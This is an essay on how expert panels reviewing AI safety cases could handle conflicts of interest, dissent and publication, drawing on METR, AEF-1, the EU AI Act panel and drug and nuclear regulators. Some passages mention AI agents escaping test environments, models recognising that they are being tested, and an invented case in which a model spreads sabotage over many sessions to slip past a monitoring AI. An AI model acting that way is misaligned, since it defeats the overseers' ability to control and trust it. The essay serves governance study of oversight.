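The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. It requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in their organisation. A checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

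On 3 December 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised these rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointing out that the checklist asks only about people's current jobs. It misses a job they left last month, a consulting contract that has just ended and an offer they are considering. Scientific journals usually look back several years. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

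In METR's November study, for example, one team member had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and declined it. The study's AEF-1 checklist accurately recorded "no" under simultaneous employment, but METR disclosed the talks separately, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Under section 208, a government adviser in the same job talks would have had to withdraw or get a waiver.

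Bak-Coleman also objected that the checklist has no specific question about siblings or friends who own shares in the developer. Section 208 doesn't count siblings' shares either, but the FDA can still apply its appearance standard. AEF-1 has a general duty to disclose conflicts, and evaluators decide for themselves what it covers.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule Goodfire out as an assessor. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, OpenAI could use the investment to discredit a critical report from Goodfire, as drug companies in Europe have done with experts' ties to rivals.

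The newsletter writer SE Gyges attacked METR more broadly in September, before Anthropic announced its new terms. Gyges (2026) answered the question in the title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a flat no. Gyges quoted METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to decline the audit.

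Gyges also traced METR's funding. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free *tokens*, the units in which the companies sell use of their models. Gyges thought these were worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had money from the foundation Coefficient Giving. That foundation's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspected that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but acknowledged having no proof. METR has other donors, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it probably doesn't depend on any single $10 million grant.

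Companies pay the accountants who audit them, but Anthropic does not pay METR, so Gyges's comparison with accountants is less damaging than it looks. The objection about power is much stronger. A bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's count, and stays at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. METR noted in its November study that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bak-Coleman made the same point about AEF-1, which has no way to stop an evaluator from softening a report to be invited back.

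Another tie came up after METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading developers are well qualified to test models. Panels on vaccines and gene-splicing faced the same shortage of unconnected experts.

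METR has written that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that its public report understated how fast the company was moving. This is evidence that METR isn't just trying to please Anthropic. But METR also accepted the company's conclusion about risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, though the risk may have been low each time. Nobody yet knows whether METR would publish a finding that a model was too dangerous to use, or what Anthropic would do about it.

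### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU has the closest thing to a public panel for advanced AI. Under Article 68 of its 2024 AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A 2025 Commission regulation allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

The panel's conflict rules are stricter than AEF-1 in some respects. Members must have up-to-date expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the one under review. They may not take instructions from anyone and must each publish a declaration of interests. The Commission's AI Office must also have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The FDA, by contrast, judges ties mostly drug by drug and never publishes its members' full disclosure forms. The effect of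 the panel's rules will depend heavily on whether the Commission counts someone as "independent" if they left an AI company two years ago, or if their university laboratory runs on a company's grants. A very strict reading would exclude many of the people who know the newest models best.

The panel is an advisory committee that can raise concerns on its own initiative. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission may then evaluate the model, and can appoint panel members to do so. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal and fine the company.

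That makes the Commission the only body in this section that can force a model off the market against the developer's wishes. It can't act as a licensing board, because the Act doesn't require approval before release. The Act also exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, so the panel might have little to say about a model that a company uses only for its own research. METR's November finding concerned that kind of use, since the fear is that a company's own models will speed up its research beyond anyone's control.

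### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers learn a great deal from employees, so they need employees to feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

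The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets evaluators in has to control what information gets out, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a fair concern. The public accounts don't establish what information passed to METR or whether Korbak had permission to share it, so outsiders can't judge the dispute.

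The US nuclear regulator's "differing professional opinion" procedure deals with part of this problem by separating whether an employee is right from whether the employee broke a rule. The agency can still disagree with the employee, as it did with the inspector at Diablo Canyon. OpenAI, which the researchers were assessing, also investigated their conduct and decided the penalty.

Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI's rules for its four outside assessors covered discussions with employees. Staff who talk to those assessors will know that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute involving METR. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, a cautious employee may now tell an outside reviewer less.

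## How could a panel that approves AI safety cases handle conflicts and dissent?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research laid much of the groundwork for today's AI, wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026).

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a system, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need separate permission to train a very large model and to deploy it. Before training, it would tell a new regulator what it planned to build, how capable it expected the model to become and how it would protect the model from theft. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on safety requirements and tests for each. The developer would run the tests, and a board at the regulator would check the results, repeat a sample of the tests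 and look for gaps in the safety argument. If the model passed, the developer could legally deploy it only under the conditions the regulator listed.

Agreeing on the requirements before the final tests makes it harder for either side to change the pass mark afterwards. But the FAA's record is a warning about letting companies check their own products. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, which leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad that killed 346 people. *Who Can Say No* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the FAA had let Boeing check much of its own aircraft. An AI regulator with few experts would be tempted to do the same, since the developer knows its model best.

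### Advice or a decision

Buhl and colleagues suggest starting with provisional bodies that mainly give advice and feedback on safety cases, and later giving them the power to make decisions. Regulators could at first require developers to submit safety cases without being able to block a release, then add enforcement powers if there was evidence that future models would be seriously dangerous. An advisory panel can learn from its mistakes while its verdicts have few consequences.

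The risk is that the second stage, when the panel's refusals become binding, never comes. Companies would gain the credibility of expert review without any chance of being blocked, and officials are rarely quick to give up discretion. The RAC's powers shrank over time, and it lost the power to approve gene-transfer trials partly because researchers complained of delay. To prevent this, a law could specify the event that makes the panel's refusals binding, such as a model passing a stated capability threshold.

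Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a narrower power that could start sooner. An independent supervisor inside each company could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting AI agents act outside a test environment. The supervisor could impose a brief emergency stop that only an outside body could extend, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal. The arrangement could begin as a contract.

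They concede that a company facing the loss of years of work if stopped could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, so lasting oversight would need legislation. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. A supervisor may also not use the powers it has. The Swiss bank regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

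### Appointment, removal and pay

An official who can replace a whole panel can change its advice, as happened with the American vaccine committee in 2025. Fixed terms make this harder, especially if the official can't end them early.

Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose an independent body of five to seven people. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of their fellow members could remove them. No company or fund that the body judges would have a seat. The body would publish verdicts on whether companies' accounts of who controls their AI are credible. It would not inspect models, but a panel that approves safety cases could adopt its rules.

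A rule that only colleagues can remove a member also protects a panel whose members share a mistaken outlook. None of them will vote to remove the others, and an elected government could do nothing until their terms ran out. A middle course would let the official remove individual members for a cause stated in writing, and the member could challenge the removal in court. Staggered terms would still let a new government change the panel gradually.

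The plan would pay members from a pool, with no contributor supplying more than 20% of the money. That requires at least five contributors, and the industry has only a handful of leading developers, so the pool would also collect from large investors. A government could pay the panel from taxes instead, but it would then control the budget. Buhl and colleagues add that regulators may need to pay more than usual to attract people from private companies. Low pay also creates a conflict of interest, because members may hope for jobs at the companies they review.

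### Ties that exclude a member

The proposals differ most over share ownership. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of recommendations for independent audits of AI companies, would forbid the lead auditor to own shares directly in the audited company. Everyone else on the audit would only have to disclose theirs, because many experts on frontier AI own such shares. The recommendations also include public registers of interests and a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited.

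*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) is stricter. It proposes a panel to review safety claims made to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Members would have to withdraw if they held more of the developer's shares than a standard index fund would give them, had received funding from the developer in the past 24 months, had a close relative on its staff, or had written a paper with the people submitting the claim in the past five years.

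The rule on shares seems right for anyone who votes. Shares in a fast-growing AI company can make up most of a former employee's wealth, and they may be hard to sell quickly if the company is private. The rule on co-authors would probably exclude too many people. Papers from large AI laboratories can have hundreds of authors, so two people may be co-authors without ever having met. A shorter period, or a rule that counted only close collaborators, would make more sense.

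AI researchers may depend on a developer for access, a tie that drug panels rarely have to consider. A researcher who owns no shares and receives no money may still need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models or use large amounts of computing for free, and losing that access could end a research programme. An AI panel should ask its members specifically about such access on its disclosure form, since a rule on "funding" might miss it.

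Pham-Kanter's study of FDA panels suggests considering how many companies a member depends on. The evidence on that point was weak, but someone who relies on one AI developer has more to lose by offending it than someone who works with five. The conference proposal applies a version of this test to evaluation organisations, whose staff may serve if no single developer provides most of the organisation's funding. An organisation that got 49% of its money from one developer would pass, so the limit should be much lower.

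Governments could also remove some conflicts without removing the member, by requiring developers to give qualified researchers access on equal terms. A company then couldn't punish a critic by withdrawing access. This wouldn't resolve conflicts from shares, consulting fees or hopes of a job. If a specialist with those ties can't be replaced, the FDA's practice of letting a member join the discussion without voting is a reasonable compromise, though the specialist may still sway the members who vote.

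### Written judgements and simultaneous votes

The six outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case first read it separately and noted their own concerns. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends doing this before any group discussion, to prevent groupthink. Ideally, reviewers would also decide which parts of the argument are weakest before reading which parts the developer considers weakest.

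Besides taking time, writing down judgements first may lead members to defend them out of pride, especially if everyone will later read them. The panel could keep these judgements private and, after the final vote, publish only how many members changed their minds. That would show outsiders whether the discussion mattered without embarrassing members who were persuaded by colleagues.

Simultaneous voting is easy to adopt, and it prevents the copying that Newham and Midjord detected on FDA panels. But it forces members to turn a conditional opinion into a yes or no. Conditions are especially important for AI, since a member might accept a safety case for use by 50 companies but not by the general public. The panel could vote separately on each proposed use.

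Voting separately on each step of the argument is riskier. Suppose a safety case depends on three claims, all of which must be true. On a panel of nine, three members doubt only the first claim, three doubt only the second, and three doubt only the third. Every claim then passes by 6 to 3, although no member believes the whole argument. Votes on individual claims can show the developer where to improve, but the panel should also vote on the conclusion.

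### Who signs a dissent

A panel could publish signed opinions, the minority's reasons without names, or only the vote count. Under the conference proposal, members would sign the panel's statement by role rather than by name, whereas the FDA requires open votes.

Open votes suit the FDA because it worries mostly about interests that members share with companies. An AI panel has more reason to worry that members fear a company, because a few developers control the models, the computing power and many of the jobs in the field. Anonymous votes could protect members, but they would stop outsiders from comparing votes with declared ties, as researchers did with the FDA's panels. In a group of nine, people would probably guess who cast each vote anyway. Signed opinions, with legal protection for members' jobs and their access to models and computing power, seem better than anonymity.

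Developers' employees need more protection, since a company can dismiss them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would tell the supervisor who had objected to a decision inside the company but keep that name from the public, and would name the person who overrode the objection. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-led project to build very advanced AI, recommends procedures that try to resolve a dissent over channels that only report it to leaders. Its model is the nuclear regulator's "differing professional opinion". The objector could stay anonymous by having a stand-in argue the case to a panel of three, and could appeal. In a small team, however, the technical details of an objection may identify the person who raised it.

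### Reasons for overruling, and the right to publish

The FDA released the memos from both sides of the eteplirsen dispute, so outsiders could judge its decision, which they could not do with the AEC's decision on the Fermi plant. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing every override with the name of the person responsible and the reason. They would also record the supervisor's decisions not to act, since an official can allow a risk without overruling anyone.

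Requiring officials to give reasons for how they respond to a panel's advice can lead them to avoid consulting it, and the FDA has shown how easily an agency can stop holding panel meetings. The law should therefore specify which models go to the panel, for example all those above a stated level of capability. The official should also have to answer the panel's main objections, because saying only that the agency "considered" the advice doesn't explain the decision.

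The panel would also need rules on what it may publish. The developer could have a veto, as Anthropic did over METR's October 2026 review, or the right to redact particular passages. A law could instead let the panel publish whatever it judged necessary, with a court or a security agency settling disputes over secrets. If the panel's right to publish were only in a contract, it would end when the developer stopped renewing the contract.

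Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, makes a good case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Cotra argues that companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, since legal and social barriers stop them from sharing details privately. Publishing the evidence would also let outside scientists join the debate, and they gain much less from faster development than company employees do. Readers could then judge whether a reviewer's investigation was careful or lenient, which they can't do from a general conclusion alone.

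The main objection is that a detailed report could help someone build or misuse a dangerous model. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's case suggest that the developer state that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have the developer give a reason and a time limit for each secret. These rules wouldn't let the public check the evidence, but they would make it harder to hide a weak argument behind a claim of confidentiality.

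### When the model changes

In the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger, the FDA and the researchers reversed a safety change that the RAC had secured, and nobody told the committee. AI developers change their models far more often than doctors change a trial, so a panel needs a rule about which changes developers must bring back to it for review.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits how much a model may change before the developer must write a new safety case. It allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and for further training of up to about 10% of the original computation. A discovery, such as a new way for users to get around the safeguards, could also trigger an update. *Certified Safe* is stricter about changes made while the regulator is still checking a model. After any further training, the developer would have to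 repeat a large, representative sample of the tests.

DeepMind's safety case shows why amounts of computation aren't enough. The case depended on the model lacking certain abilities, including an understanding of its own situation. The outside reviewers noted that some of these abilities make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to add abilities that its safety case assumed the model lacked. They wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

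Their review took about 78 working days, so nine panel members giving it one day a week would need almost nine weeks. If a developer changed its model every month, the panel would still be reviewing the first version when the third came out. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings carried from one version to the next. They want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Neither figure measures safety, but a widening gap would suggest that reviewers were falling behind.

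Reviewing every update in full could also make people less safe by delaying repairs to dangerous faults. The conference proposal reserves its full panel for the claims that matter most to governance. An approval panel could similarly appoint two or three members to decide within days whether a change breaks one of the safety case's assumptions. The developer shouldn't make that judgement alone, since it gains from calling every change minor. Urgent repairs could go ahead at once, and the panel could review them afterwards.

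### How far the comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison say AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is a useful lesson. The comparison between an AI safety panel and drug or reactor panels also fails in several respects.

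A ban on all industry ties is impractical because too few AI experts are free of them, but panel members can still recuse themselves from particular decisions. The panel can also recruit from other fields. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case combined AI experts with specialists in the safety of complex systems. Some of the reviewers had never worked on safety cases before, but the team still found serious gaps.

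Secrecy is harder to deal with. Drug companies have trade secrets too, but the FDA can usually publish enough of the evidence for a public debate. Some AI evidence describes how to make models more capable, so publishing it could spread the danger the panel is assessing. The panel therefore can't always hold fully open meetings, but it can still publish its votes, its reasons and a list of what it is withholding.

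Test results are also weaker evidence for AI models than for drugs, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Cotra adds that developers report results on many tests of good behaviour, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. A panel should give such results less weight than an FDA committee gives a well-run trial, and look for other evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in ordinary use.

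Drug panels can also wait until a company wants to sell something, but an AI developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it, if it ever does. Partly for this reason, *Certified Safe* puts its first approval before training. It also lists unauthorised internal use as a major enforcement problem. A panel that reviewed only public releases would miss the use that worried METR in November 2026, when METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

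The most serious difference is that nobody has agreed on what would show an advanced AI model to be safe. Cotra thinks proposals to verify companies' claims and audit their safety cases risk putting "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra values outside review, but thinks evaluators should first produce much more evidence about the risks, working as scientists rather than auditors. On that view, an approval panel would be premature, because its members would be voting on their intuitions and the public would mistake the result for a scientific finding.

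Buhl and colleagues partly agree. They say decision-makers should not rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and warn that review without clear standards gives a regulator more room to favour a company. But they also think sufficiently advanced systems should not be used until someone can write an adequate safety case for them. If experts can't tell whether a model is safe, the developer can't either, and it is the panel's job to say so. In 1956 the reactor committee wrote that the evidence for the Fermi plant was insufficient, without relying on a settled test.

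The RAC also began without a settled standard, and could relax its strict early rules as evidence came in. An AI panel could follow that example only in part. Biologists could gather evidence from small experiments in sealed laboratories, whereas during tests in 2026 AI agents got out of the environments meant to contain them. A panel that required proof nobody yet knows how to supply would be imposing a ban, which is a decision for elected officials.

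A panel could also build up a standard case by case through its decisions. *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) describes a proposal for expert boards modelled on the FDA and on the boards that approve research on human subjects. They would keep the risk levels of the EU's AI Act but sort systems into them by precedent instead of a fixed list. Precedent can adapt to inventions that lawmakers didn't foresee, but it can also preserve early mistakes, so the first members' conflicts of interest would matter more than usual.

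Cotra's argument is strong against a panel that certifies models as safe, but much weaker against an advisory panel that publishes what the evidence does and doesn't support, because that panel would help produce the standards Cotra says are missing.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that finds and repairs security flaws in other companies' software. The developer argues in its safety case that the model can't cause severe harm because it works in short sessions and a second AI system monitors everything it does. Six of the nine panel members reject this argument because the developer tested the second system only against obvious sabotage. Of the three who accept it, one owns shares in the developer and another runs an institute that depends on the developer for access to unreleased models.

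The official in charge approves the model anyway, because companies need to repair their software before attackers find the flaws. A month later, the developer gives the model a memory that lasts from one session to the next.

Under weak rules, the two members tell the official about their ties in private, and both vote. The panel announces that it voted 6 to 3 against the safety case. The developer is allowed to redact the panel's report, so it removes the majority's account of the tests as confidential but leaves the minority's reassuring opinion almost intact. The official says that experts were divided and that the agency considered all views. Outsiders can't see what the majority objected to, or that two of the three supporters had reasons to please the developer.

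The developer announces the memory as a new feature, and nobody reviews it. The model could now spread sabotage over many sessions, each of which would look harmless to the monitoring system. If something went wrong later, investigators would have to work out whether the panel had foreseen it, using a report with the important pages missing.

Under strong rules, the shareholder withdraws. The head of the institute answers technical questions and then leaves before the final discussion. The other seven write down their judgements, discuss them and vote at the same time. If they hold the same opinions as before, the result is 6 to 1. The panel publishes both signed opinions with a list of the redacted material.

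The official would find it harder to call that result a division among experts. In the earlier model, where each member is right 70% of the time, the odds that the majority is right are about 13 to 1 with a margin of three votes and about 69 to 1 with a margin of five. As before, the real odds would be much lower. But if the two members with ties had been among the six, their withdrawal would have left a vote of 4 to 3, and the official would have had more reason to trust their own judgement.

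The panel only advises, so the official can still approve the model but must answer the objection about the tests. They might write that leaving software unrepaired is the greater risk, but limit sales to 50 companies and give the developer 60 days to test the monitoring system against subtle sabotage. The official may be right, but because the reasons are public, other experts can question the comparison of risks, and anyone can see whether the developer meets the deadline.

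The plan to add memory automatically goes back to the panel, because the safety case covered only short, separate sessions. Within days, two members confirm that the change invalidates the safety case's argument. The developer can keep selling the old version to the 50 companies but must wait to add the memory. If the full review needed as much work as the review of DeepMind's case, it would take the seven voting members about 11 weeks at one day a week. Working full-time, they could finish in a little over two weeks, but few leading researchers would give up their own work to be available whenever a developer changed its model.
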